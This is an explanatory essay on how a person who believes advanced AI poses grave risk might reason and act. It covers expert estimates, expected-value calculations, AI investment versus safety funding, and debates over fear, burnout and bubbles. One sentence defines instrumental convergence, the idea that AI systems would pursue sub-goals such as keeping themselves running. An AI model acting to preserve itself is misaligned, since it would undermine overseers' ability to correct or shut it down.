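# Acting on the belief that advanced AI poses grave risk, amid heavy private investment in building it

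## The question and the figures behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though writers set the bar in different places. Some of the largest companies in the world are trying to build it. Many AI researchers, and many people outside the field, think that building it carries a grave risk, meaning a probability too large to ignore that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. People also disagree about those who hold this belief. Critics say that fear of AGI paralyses people and that nobody so afraid can act effectively. Others reply that concern is reasonable when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the technology, and that a person can act on that concern. Some doubt that the people who profess the belief really hold it, since they live much like everyone else. Some who work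 on the problem say that they hold the belief without much fear.

Suppose Ruth, a data analyst at a hospital, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. On Friday, 30 October 2026, she reads Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026), a round-up of company results in Fortune magazine that calls the spending on AI "monstrous". On Monday she has to decide what to do. She could go to work as usual, give part of her salary to safety work (research, policy and advocacy meant to lower the risk from advanced AI), look for a job in that field, or write to her representative. She could also spend the day at her desk reading forecasts and do none of these.

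People who argue about someone like Ruth tend to treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether her belief is warranted, which depends on evidence about AI, not on her state of mind. The second is what the belief gives her reason to do, which depends on what her money and hours would change. The third is whether she can keep doing it, which depends on her sleep, her temperament, her friends and how she takes bad news. She might be right about the risk but unable to do anything useful about it, or she might find something useful to do and soon give up.

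### How experts rate the risk

Ten percent is within the normal range of estimates among people who work on AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites individual estimates from effectively zero, given by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99 percent, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which questioned thousands of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Roughly 40 percent of them gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes.

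Field's own survey asked 111 people how far they agreed with nine statements. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures total 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think people exaggerate the danger and still want researchers to work on it.

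Opinion differed sharply by profession. Asked whether the risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The least concerned respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Field concludes that explaining such ideas more clearly would help. Perhaps it would, but low concern could also explain the lack of knowledge, since people who find a worry silly seldom read about it.

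The sample is too limited to settle much. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, so people with strong views may be over-represented. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. The survey also defined AGI strictly, as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, and Field warns that answers in this area become outdated within a few years. Ruth therefore can't look up the right number, but she can say that hers is well within the range of informed opinion.

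### What a rational agent would do

A rational agent, in the sense that matters here, is one whose beliefs follow the evidence and who chooses the action with the best expected result by its own values. To find the expected value of an action, Ruth would list the ways it could turn out, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability given that action, and add the products:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

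Here *a* is the action, *o* stands for each possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if she takes the action, and V(o) is how good the outcome is by her own standards.

Suppose she could spend a hundred hours of her evenings on a campaign for outside testing of AI models, and that this would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, from 10 percent to 9.9999999 percent. If a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the expected gain is 8 billion × one billionth, or 8 lives. She could instead work those hours as paid overtime, give the wages to a health charity, and save an expected tenth of a life. The campaign would then save 80 times as many lives in expectation. But if her hours would lower the risk by only one in a trillion, the campaign would save an expected 0.008 lives, and she should take the overtime. The two options are equal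 if her hours would lower the risk by one in 80 billion.

These numbers are made up, and Ruth would struggle to say which is nearest the truth. Still, they show that the expected gain depends on how much her hours change the risk. Her 10 percent estimate only limits how large that change can be, because she cannot remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the risk at 90 percent and sees no way of changing it has less reason to join the campaign than someone who puts it at 1 percent and does see a way. Ruth's hours could also raise the risk, for example if a clumsy campaign hardened the opposition. If she thought there was a 60 percent chance that they would cut the risk by one in a billion and a 40 percent chance that they would raise it by as much, the expected gain would shrink from 8 lives to 1.6.

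An action is effective if it lowers the risk enough to justify the effort. There is a separate dispute about whether one person can take any such action, given that extra money and effort may bring diminishing returns.

Ruth should also consider how long she is likely to keep going. If she knows from past experience that she would drop out after twenty hours, the hundred-hour plan is not really open to her, and she should base her comparison on what twenty hours would do. Her tendency to give up affects what she has reason to do on Monday, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

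### Fear that fits and fear that helps

That calculation does not include fear. Fear is an emotion that arouses the body and draws attention, while concern is the judgement that a risk is serious enough to call for action. A person can make that judgement whether or not they feel afraid. Much of the disagreement over people like Ruth is about whether the fear that often comes with concern helps them.

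*The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), by the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, distinguishes whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is a good emotion to have. On their account, an emotion presents its object as being a certain way, as fear presents its object as dangerous, and it is fitting if the object really is that way. An emotion can be wrong in shape, as when someone fears a thing that is no danger, or in size, as when someone has an enormous fear of a slight danger. A cruel joke can be funny, so that amusement fits it, even though it may be wrong to laugh. The moralistic fallacy is to infer that an emotion does not fit its object from the fact that it would be wrong to feel it.

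D'Arms and Jacobson were mainly concerned with moral objections, but their point also applies to practical ones. A climber on an icy ledge has good reason to find the drop frightening, even though trembling hands make a fall more likely. The harm from trembling is not evidence that the drop is shallow.

If fear keeps Ruth awake at night and useless by day, she has a good reason to get rid of the fear, perhaps by reading less news or talking to a friend or a doctor, but no reason yet to revise her 10 percent. The reverse inference fails too, because even if 10 percent is right and her fear fits, she may be better off without it. (The definition doesn't answer the hard question of how much fear would fit a one-in-ten chance of everyone's death.) Paralysis is the failure to act on a belief because of the distress or hopelessness that comes with it. The charge of paralysis is about what fear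 does to people, so a critic who concludes from it that AI is safe commits the fallacy.

### What the companies spend

The spending Ruth read about is capital expenditure, the money companies put into lasting assets, here mostly data centres and chips. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) described the plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as "a boom without a parallel this century". By the end of October, the four companies were forecasting $720 to $740 billion for 2026. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, as Chittum reported. Meta forecast $135 to $145 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Alphabet told investors on its earnings call to expect $195 to $205 billion, as quoted by the technology blogger Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow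 the CAPEX*.

Wider counts give larger totals. The market research firm TrendForce adds Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It puts the nine companies' spending at $957 billion for 2026, up 106 percent from 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Melissa Otto, an S&P Global analyst whom Gerut cites, expects spending on technology infrastructure as a whole to reach $790 billion in 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025. For 2027, she forecasts $1.2 trillion and TrendForce forecasts more than $1.5 trillion.

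A good part of this spending has little to do with frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion to its cloud unit, which rents out ordinary computing as well as AI. Alphabet says that the vast majority of its spending goes on AI infrastructure, but that includes data centres that run existing models for customers as well as those that train new ones.

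Some of the growth in spending also comes from higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory chips would take up 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending this year. In October, TrendForce forecast that AI server shipments would grow by 32 percent in 2026 while spending more than doubled. Newer servers are more powerful, so shipments understate the growth in computing power, but the companies are also paying more for some of the same parts.

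Capital expenditure also excludes most salaries, including those of many researchers who design the models, and can leave out buildings that a company rents. Meta, for instance, is funding only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease once they are ready.

### What goes to safety work

Philanthropic funders gave about $0.55 billion to AI safety work in 2025, and their plans for 2026 come to about $1.8 billion. Both totals cover eleven funders. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accounts for about $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Most of the remaining growth comes from two sources. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, moved about $60 million in 2025 and looks set to move $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation,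 a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026.

The 2026 total is a rough estimate. The Longview figure is double what Longview moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation figure is a guess at how much of a $1 billion budget for several causes will go to this one. The total also counts some money twice, because funders give to one another.

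| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of nine cloud companies (TrendForce) | about $465 billion | $957 billion |
| Capital expenditure on technology infrastructure (Otto, S&P Global) | $404 billion | $790 billion |
| Philanthropic money for safety work | about $0.55 billion | about $1.8 billion |
| Capital expenditure per philanthropic dollar | roughly $730 to $850 | roughly $440 to $530 |

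The four American companies' forecast capital expenditure for 2026 is alone about 400 times the $1.8 billion that these funders expect to give to AI safety. That ratio has fallen because giving roughly tripled in a year while capital expenditure doubled. The gap in dollars still nearly doubled, and the four companies now spend more in an average day than the funders expect to give in the year. People worried about AI often repeat an out-of-date ratio of 10,000 to 1 between spending on capabilities work, which aims to make AI systems more powerful, and spending on safety. For that ratio to hold now, capabilities spending would have to be $18 trillion.

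Even 400 to 1 is a poor guide to the balance of effort. The capital expenditure figure includes Amazon's warehouses and expensive memory chips, while the safety figure leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams. Adding that spending would lower the ratio further. Safety research also consists largely of people's time, whereas capital expenditure buys buildings and machines, so spending on the two would differ even if society cared about them equally.

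Counting people avoids some of these problems, since a count can include staff at companies and in government. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical count includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute. The estimates are rough because the author listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and made "an intuitive guess" for each.

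Some readers of the analysis thought its estimate was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40. Another noticed that the new version had raised the estimates for earlier years, and inferred that the true current total might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a separate rough estimate for the AI companies and concluded that their safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. If Ruth changed jobs, she would join a field of perhaps one or two thousand people, fewer than many large hospitals employ.

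## The view that fear of AI paralyses and misleads

Some of the sharpest criticism of fear about AI comes from people who take the risk seriously themselves. Valentine, who writes under that name on the web forum LessWrong, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit whose workshops on clear thinking led some attendees into AI safety. In *Here's the exit* (November 2022), a LessWrong post, he described having once used terror of the world's end much as an addict uses a drug, and invited readers with the same habit to sober up. In a gentler post, *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), he calls AI a real concern but argues that two decades of frightening people into action have worked badly and may have done harm.

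Critics of fear often make two claims together. The weak claim is that fear harms the work of some people who feel it, and the strong one is that fear produces the belief in grave risk. An online essay, *Paranoia, cognitive biases, and catastrophic thought patterns*, comes close to the strong claim when it traces the more extreme stories about AI to "deeper psychological forces". Valentine has moved between the two. In 2022 he wrote that people must be living in a kind of illusion to be terrified of the end of the world. In the discussion under the 2025 post, his best guess was that the doom is "exaggerated but not fabricated".

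### The burning house and the quicksand

Valentine argues that fear prepares the body to run or fight, which helps against a danger that will be over in minutes. In *Here's the exit* he wrote that if your body is in a state of emergency but your survival does not depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are not seeing reality accurately. AI risk plays out over years, and nothing Ruth does this morning will settle it.

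The evolutionary part of this argument is too simple. One LessWrong commenter pointed out in a related discussion that famine or a hostile faction within the tribe could threaten our ancestors for months. It is also doubtful that the body's fear response can show whether a danger is real, since fear can be warranted even when it doesn't help against the danger.

The practical part holds up better, and Valentine explains it by comparing two houses. If a house is on fire, it makes sense to alarm the people inside, because they can get out if they move at once. If a house is sinking into quicksand over several decades, the people inside will die just as surely if they do nothing, but they can't stay alarmed for that long, and they can't escape by running outside. Frightening them would only leave them exhausted and scared in the same sinking house. Valentine adds that people burn out when a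 problem feels dire and their efforts seem to make no difference.

Which house is the better comparison depends on how soon dangerous AI will arrive and whether anyone has a remedy, and people who work on the problem disagree about both. Someone who expects AGI within two years has some reason to compare the situation to a fire. One reader of the 2025 post thought that most people should take things more easily now and sprint as the end gets near. On that view, relaxing in 2028 would be the wrong policy. Another reader, who had tried working harder for a while and burned out at once, thought that work done now counts for more because the world is only starting to form its views on AI. Both readers treated effort as something people can use up, so they accepted much of Valentine's point.

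Fear of AI has harmed some people. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes messages from the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. One member wrote of "months of grief", and another had trouble sleeping, eating and focusing. A LessWrong commenter said they were burned out for nearly a year and wept at night after reading an essay on why AI would probably kill everyone. But a critic of the movement selected the PauseAI messages and shared them on Twitter, and even he said that not everyone in the group was affected, so these cases don't show how common such harm is.

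Fear can also come just before action. In *sam's shortform*, a series of short LessWrong posts, sam describes sobbing in the shower one evening on finally feeling that the world was going to end. After that, sam resolved to do whatever seemed most useful, however unpleasant, and started a PauseAI group in Phoenix, at first alone. The first job was handing out flyers, which terrified sam, who has social anxiety, but almost everyone was nice about it and sam had fun. It's hard to say whether the dread caused the action, and controlled experiments are a better guide to what fear usually does. Still, cases like this one are difficult to reconcile with the claim that terror always paralyses.

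### What the belief does to ordinary life

AI risk can upset people's lives in ways other than fear. Anna Salamon, another co-founder of CFAR, spent twelve years talking with a few hundred people who were starting to take the prospect of transformative AI seriously. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she guessed that doing so often disrupts people more than losing a childhood religion does.

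Salamon compares the disruption to losing religious faith. Believers and atheists mostly agree that it is worth getting out of bed and that it is fine to care about one's friends. Yet people who lose their faith often become unsure of both for a while, because they had learned to justify them by reference to God. Good reasons remain, but finding them takes work. Salamon thinks that people who come to believe in AI risk go through something similar. A person who used to buy a hot cocoa now and then, when there was nothing important to do with the money, starts to wonder whether buying one means not caring about the world. Someone else goes to the beach because resting to prevent burnout is on a to-do list, and finds that the friends there are making "meaningless mouth-noises". Others stop learning mathematics or history for pleasure, or let a near-stranger at an AI safety organisation make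 their career decisions.

One of her examples, which could be Ruth on Monday morning, is a person at a day job that used to provide skills and satisfaction but now seems to help no one while the world is at stake. If Ruth reasons like that, she may do her hospital work badly without doing anything about AI.

Both writers also worry about honesty. Valentine says that over the years he has seen people justify bad means by good ends, deceive others about what their projects were for, and dismiss outsiders as "NPCs", the video-game term for characters no player controls. He blames terror and burnout, and admits his own past isn't spotless. A reader who doubted that respected members of the community talk this way asked for examples of "NPC". Valentine had none to hand and said he had come across the word most often about ten years earlier.

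According to Salamon, an argument can lead people to be dishonest even when they aren't panicking. If the fate of the world is at stake, a person may conclude that getting results matters more than telling the truth. She answers that honesty has other benefits, many of which grow with the stakes. Getting rid of fear would not help someone who calmly reasons their way into lying, because that person needs a better argument.

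Salamon also worries that getting people to consider AI risk can harm their judgement. People normally protect themselves from strange ideas with rough habits, such as saying "I don't know" when they lack solid evidence, distrusting groups that seem off, and pursuing several goals instead of one. She calls these habits part of an "epistemic immune system". They can stop a person from thinking about AI risk, so teachers who want students to consider it may weaken the habits. A student may then reach a true belief about AI but be less protected against later false ones. By Salamon's own account, CFAR's workshops sometimes had this effect.

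She does not conclude that people should distance themselves from the subject. Some people who told her that AI risk was only abstract to them burst into tears when she asked certain questions. She also thinks that research goes better when people can picture a problem vividly, as mathematicians try to see why a theorem is true instead of just following the proof. Her remedy is for newcomers to talk to people who have been through the same thing and hear why hobbies and honesty still matter.

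All this evidence comes from what two founders of one organisation saw. Most of the people they met had chosen to attend workshops on changing how they think, and may have been unusually open to upheaval. The descriptions are detailed and consistent with each other, but they don't show how common these experiences are.

### How a group can talk itself into alarm

Valentine suggests that when frightened people meet, they tell one another how terrible things are, and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation. Gloomy predictions also spread further because their gloom attracts attention. The result resembles a Shepard tone, a sound made of overlapping notes that seems to rise for ever while it repeats. The situation seems worse each year than the year before, and people can always give sensible reasons why.

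Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed with part of this. In his reply to the 2025 post, he said that coverage of AI forecasts leans towards very early dates for AGI, and that many people will wrongly conclude that experts confidently predicted them. He thought there was a respectable reason for this, since governments need to act now only if AGI is coming soon. Another reader replied that this is not why such forecasts spread, and that it would be a coincidence if sensationalism produced exactly as much attention as good strategy requires.

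For Ruth, the question is how much to discount other people's alarm. Suppose that part of her 10 percent comes from seeing how worried people in the field are. She can treat their alarm as evidence and weigh it by asking how much likelier it would be if AI were dangerous than if it were not:

odds after = odds before × P(alarm | danger) / P(alarm | no danger)

To use invented figures, if she started at about 3.6 percent, which is odds of 1 to 27, and thought the alarm three times as likely if the danger was real as if it was not, she would end up at odds of 1 to 9, or 10 percent. If Valentine persuaded her that the group would have become just as alarmed either way, the ratio would be 1, and she should go back to 3.6 percent. If he persuaded her that the ratio was 2, she should settle on about 7 percent. Evidence of contagion would not take her to zero, however strong it was, because it removes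 one reason to believe in the danger without giving her a reason to believe in safety.

Contagion on one web forum also does little to explain why people elsewhere worry, such as the machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts survey. A reader of the 2025 post pointed out that many well-known AI scientists had signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The reader said that cranks are often convinced by arguments that experts can see are wrong, but that the statement showed this was not such a case.

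Valentine replied that good arguments that the danger is real don't show how far fear is distorting the response to it. A person can have a panic attack in a building that is on fire, and proving that there is a fire won't help them find the stairs. This is a fair defence of the claim that fear warps people's priorities, but it does little to support the claim that the danger is unreal.

### Aiming only at "not doom"

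Valentine's last complaint is that people who think only about the disaster may steer towards it. When he joined the community around LessWrong in 2011, he found people excited about making humanity wiser and perhaps sending it into space. By 2025 he heard mostly about avoiding extinction, and about whether to save for retirement or have children. He compares this focus on avoidance to taking a poisonous marker from a toddler, who will go on wanting it unless the parent offers something else, such as a colourful whisk. As an example of steering towards disaster, he cites his own organisation, CFAR, whose main effect on AI, in his view, was arguably to help inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI.

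Many of his readers liked this part, including Habryka and several others who rejected the rest. But people who want to prevent something can still have a clear direction. The campaign against smallpox aimed to get rid of a disease, and its workers knew what to do each day. For AI, one reader suggested aiming for an international framework to restrict the creation of AGI, and for research on making it safe, which could then proceed under less pressure. The OpenAI example also doesn't show that a bright vision would have worked better, since hope can lead people to found a company that speeds up AI as easily as fear can.

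### Explaining a belief by its motive

Valentine offers a story about infancy to explain why the alarm might exceed the evidence. Suppose that many clever people suffered pain so early that they had no words for it, nor even the idea of another person. The pain might affect how they see the whole world. As adults they would express it by calling the world horrifying, and when others agreed they would feel heard but not comforted, so they would have to cry louder. In *Here's the exit* he described the process as a kind of distraction, in which people who can't face an inner pain take every hint of it to be about something outside them. He says he isn't attached to the details.

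One reader of the 2025 post found this too much like Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. If someone fears AI because of something that happened in infancy, that doesn't make the arguments about AI any better or worse. Another reader said heatedly that the danger of building a superintelligence without reliable control over it doesn't depend on whether Geoffrey Hinton or other worried scientists "were held as a baby".

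Critics can use the same method against either side. A believer may want the world to end because that gives shape to a fear of death, while a sceptic may find it hard to imagine that life could change so much. Readers of the 2025 post suggested further motives for believing, including the company that comes from sharing a worry and the chance to avoid unpaid bills or housework because the world is ending. Each of these may be true of somebody, but there are so many possible motives that a critic can find one for almost any belief, so finding one proves little.

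Valentine denied that he was arguing in this way. He wanted people to agree in advance on signs that would show whether he was right, and he did not ask anyone to give up the belief in the meantime. He also reasonably pointed out that if fear is distorting a person's judgement, they will find their own alarming arguments convincing, so finding them convincing can't show that fear is absent. But a critic could say this about any belief. Ruth can avoid this problem by asking people who aren't frightened to check the arguments.

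There are plenty of such people. Under *Here's the exit*, one reader wrote that Valentine's description did not fit them, "not even a little", yet thought that AGI would probably wipe out humanity. A second reader said the same. A third worried that not being upset might be a sign of not really believing, so they tried vividly imagining the catastrophe and felt a calm sadness, with no panic. Conversely, some distressed people have less alarming views about AI. One reader of the 2025 post had a lifelong anxiety disorder but wasn't very worried about AI. Another claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the forum, but expected AGI much later than they did.

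Valentine answered that most traumatised people don't become alcoholics either, yet trauma can still cause alcoholism. That's correct, and a few volunteers in a comment thread can't show how common any of this is. They do refute the claim that nobody could believe in the danger without being afraid, but not the more careful claim that fear raises the estimates of some people who have other reasons to worry. A commenter on *Here's the exit* said that a post making only the more careful claim would have been very valuable.

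### Whether to deal with the fear first

The weak claim does not settle what frightened people should do. In the discussion of *Here's the exit*, Valentine said he saw basically no point in the kind of person he was describing working on AI risk until they had resolved this particular pain, or could at least notice it and keep it from taking over. Otherwise, he thought, much of their work would serve to distract them, and they would not know which part.

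Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed that decisions made out of deep fear often turn out badly. But he thought people could do good work while gradually coming to terms with their emotions, and expected that almost all the important work in history had come from people who were still doing so. Valentine answered that he was asking people to see through one specific illusion, not to heal every wound first. Ngo edited his comment to reflect this but still disagreed.

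Ngo has the stronger argument. Many people have done useful things while badly frightened, in wartime hospitals for example, and Valentine gives no evidence that AI is different. Valentine may be right about some jobs. Even Ngo thought the case for getting calm first was stronger for people planning high-level strategy than for those doing concrete research. A frightened strategist may have little to check a bad idea against, unlike a programmer who tests a model and can look at the results.

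The advice can also cause the paralysis it is meant to cure. Another commenter, who had experienced this and seen it happen to several friends, warned that thinking "I'm traumatized and need to fix it before I can do anything" can stop a person as completely as thinking they must save the world first. A reader who already used some of the techniques felt awful and frozen after skimming the post, and thought it told people not to trust themselves, although it was arguing against that. If Ruth spent two years preparing herself to help, she would have done no more about AI than if she had spent them reading forecasts. Gentler advice is available for people who want to work more calmly.

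### The 2028 test

To help settle some of these questions, Valentine proposed in June 2025 that people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today". He likened the plan to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. He chose the date because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, in which AI systems improve very quickly during 2027 and, in one of its two endings, wipe out humanity.

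He was thinking of his parents, who had grown up with warnings that the air would become unbreathable by the 1970s and met each later scare, from overpopulation to the year 2000 computer bug, with a weary "this again". A run of false alarms is a reason to start out doubtful about the next one, but a weaker reason than it looks. Programmers spent years fixing the year 2000 bug, so the quiet New Year doesn't show that they were wrong to worry. And nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so people would see a perfect record of survival however large the risk had been.

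Habryka objected to the date. Most of the people he knew who expected AGI fairly soon thought it would most likely come between about 2032 and 2037. He roughly estimated that an uneventful 2028 would be consistent with about 80 percent of the predictions on record. He recalled that even the *AI 2027* team thought 2029 was likelier than 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, said in the same discussion that he had expected things to move that fast when he wrote it. His estimate had since slipped by about a year, to a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028, and he had found the change "really nice, psychologically".

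Another reader objected that if little had changed by 2028, that would be evidence that AGI was further off, but very little evidence about how dangerous it would be when it came. Ruth's 10 percent depends on both. Valentine conceded that he had misjudged what people were predicting and that finding a good date was much harder than he had thought. He still wanted some way to tell whether things looked worse because they were worse or because frightened people always see them that way.

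The test is thirteen months away, and events have made it harder to apply. AI systems are far more capable than they were in June 2025, and the capital expenditure of the nine largest cloud companies has roughly doubled in a year. On those measures, January 2028 is unlikely to look like mid-2025, so the condition for reconsidering will probably not be met. Alarm has grown too. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the AI companies as in "full panic", partly over public hostility to AI, and mentioned warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity this decade. Valentine could count this in his favour, because he predicted rising alarm without a catastrophe, but someone who thinks the danger is real and growing would also have predicted rising alarm.

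The result also depends on who is asked. According to Axios, most people find AI only modestly useful, like a smarter Google search, while many who build it or use it obsessively fear that it could do terrible damage. In January 2028, the first group might well say that life feels much as it did in 2025, but the second would say that everything has changed.

Readers of the 2025 post proposed tests that could be run immediately. One reader suggested looking at what people choose to work on. Arguing about the date of AGI is gripping but of limited use for planning, whereas interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is useful but rather dry, so people driven by emotion would be expected to spend too much time on dates. The reader's impression, which was not based on a count, was that Valentine was right about a distinct group, probably a majority of those involved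 in AI safety, and wrong about the rest.

Another reader suggested measuring mood directly, with a standard questionnaire or heart-rate data from a smartwatch, and then checking whether people who took up exercise or meditation became less likely to believe in the danger. Ruth could try a version of this on herself by writing down her estimate, giving up reading forecasts at night, sleeping properly for a month and then estimating again. If the number fell although she had learned nothing new about AI, fear had probably been pushing it up. One person who commented on *Here's the exit* had been through something similar. They wrote that the post described how they used to live and would have been tremendously good advice for them then, but they still thought that AI might kill everyone.

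## The view that heavy investment makes concern reasonable

Ruth can also look for evidence beyond her own thinking. People who worry about AI often defend their concern by citing the investment figures in the article she read on Friday. The managers who approve the spending did not get their views from frightened people online, and they will lose a lot of money if AI disappoints. The argument is that if they take very powerful AI seriously, Ruth isn't being hysterical when she does the same.

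Spending on this scale might be evidence that someone will build very powerful AI soon, that companies will build it in haste, or that it will be dangerous. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. For example, someone who doubts that AI could kill anybody may be told how much Microsoft is spending, which doesn't address the doubt. The money is some evidence that powerful AI is coming soon and that companies are rushing, but hardly any evidence that the result will be dangerous, so anyone who believes in the danger needs a separate argument for it.

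### What the spending suggests about timing

Suppose Ruth's colleague Owen, who has never followed the subject, thinks there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will build AGI within ten years. (Ruth's 10 percent is her estimate for a catastrophe, not for AGI.) Owen then learns about the spending. He can apply Bayes' rule, as Ruth did with other people's alarm, and multiply his odds by how many times more likely such spending would be if AGI were near than if it were not.

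Suppose Owen thinks there would be an 80 percent chance of spending like this if AGI were near, and a 20 percent chance if it were not. The spending is four times as likely if AGI is near, so his odds that it is near rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31 percent. But Owen may remember that investors sometimes put money into a technology mainly because its price is rising. If he decides that a bubble would produce nearly the same spending, he might raise the 20 percent to about 53 percent. The ratio would then fall to 1.5, and his probability that AGI is near would be only about 14 percent.

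These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either probability and there has been only one AI boom of this size. The example shows why the size of the spending can mislead. An extra hundred billion dollars should change Owen's estimate only if that spending would be harder to explain without AGI than with it.

He should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If he had already raised his estimate because AI systems kept improving, he should raise it less when he learns of the investment, since companies are spending partly because of those improvements. Spending is still better evidence than talk, because a company that needs investors has reason to promise AGI whether or not its managers expect it, while building a data centre puts its own money at risk. But managers can expect to earn that money back by renting out computers or selling AI that helps office workers, without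 expecting AGI.

### The bubble objection

The case for a bubble appears at length in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a December 2025 post on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The author thought it highly probable that AI was in a bubble and wrote the post for readers to return to when it burst. They had read every analyst's report they could find and saw none that seriously considered artificial general intelligence. Optimists in finance, according to the post, expected AI to help people with spreadsheets, online shopping and customer support.

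Under the post, one reader suggested that market prices still implied at least a 10 percent chance of AGI. Another answered that high share prices could be justified even without AGI, because models that made most office workers much more productive would be worth a great deal. The author agreed and compared investment to chess. If computers could not play chess, AGI would clearly be a long way off, but IBM's Deep Blue played it very well in 1996, and AGI did not follow. Similarly, a lack of investment would be strong evidence that AGI is not near, while plenty of investment is only weak evidence that it is.

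This seems right, and it is a good reason for Owen to prefer 14 percent to 31. The post's other main claim, that generative AI did little of financial value, no longer holds up. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. These figures exclude Google's Gemini models, and the 2026 rate is extrapolated from a few months' growth. Still, revenue is better evidence of AI's usefulness than investment, which reflects investors' hope that customers will pay.

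The companies need revenue to grow for years to justify what they are spending, and they are increasingly spending borrowed money. The Bank of England expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. That is over twice last year's total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Earlier in the autumn, the Bank said that about $450 billion of AI debt had already been issued in 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘Not everybody always wins’*. This larger figure must include other borrowers or other kinds of loan.

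Share prices have already fallen sharply in recent months on worries about AI companies' prospects, but the Bank of England thinks they still look too high on some measures, according to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, also describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing is a particular problem for Owen. If a chip maker invests in an AI company and the AI company spends the money on the chip maker's chips, one decision to bet on AI can look like two.

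A bubble would not show that AGI is far off. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, and the country still got its railways. A crash would still be evidence against AGI being near, and people who cite the boom as evidence for it should apply the same rule to the crash. If spending collapsed next year, and Owen thought a collapse half as likely if AGI were near as if it were not, he should lower his probability that it is near from 14 percent to about 8.

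### What the money buys

Spending can also bring AGI closer, whatever investors expect. A fund manager who only wants better customer support is still paying for chips that researchers can use to build something more powerful. The effect depends on how well companies turn money into capability.

AI systems have been improving faster. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in terms of the time it takes a skilled person, for a model to complete it about half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the results, this length used to double every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year), but for more recent models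 it has doubled about every three and a half months (roughly tenfold a year).

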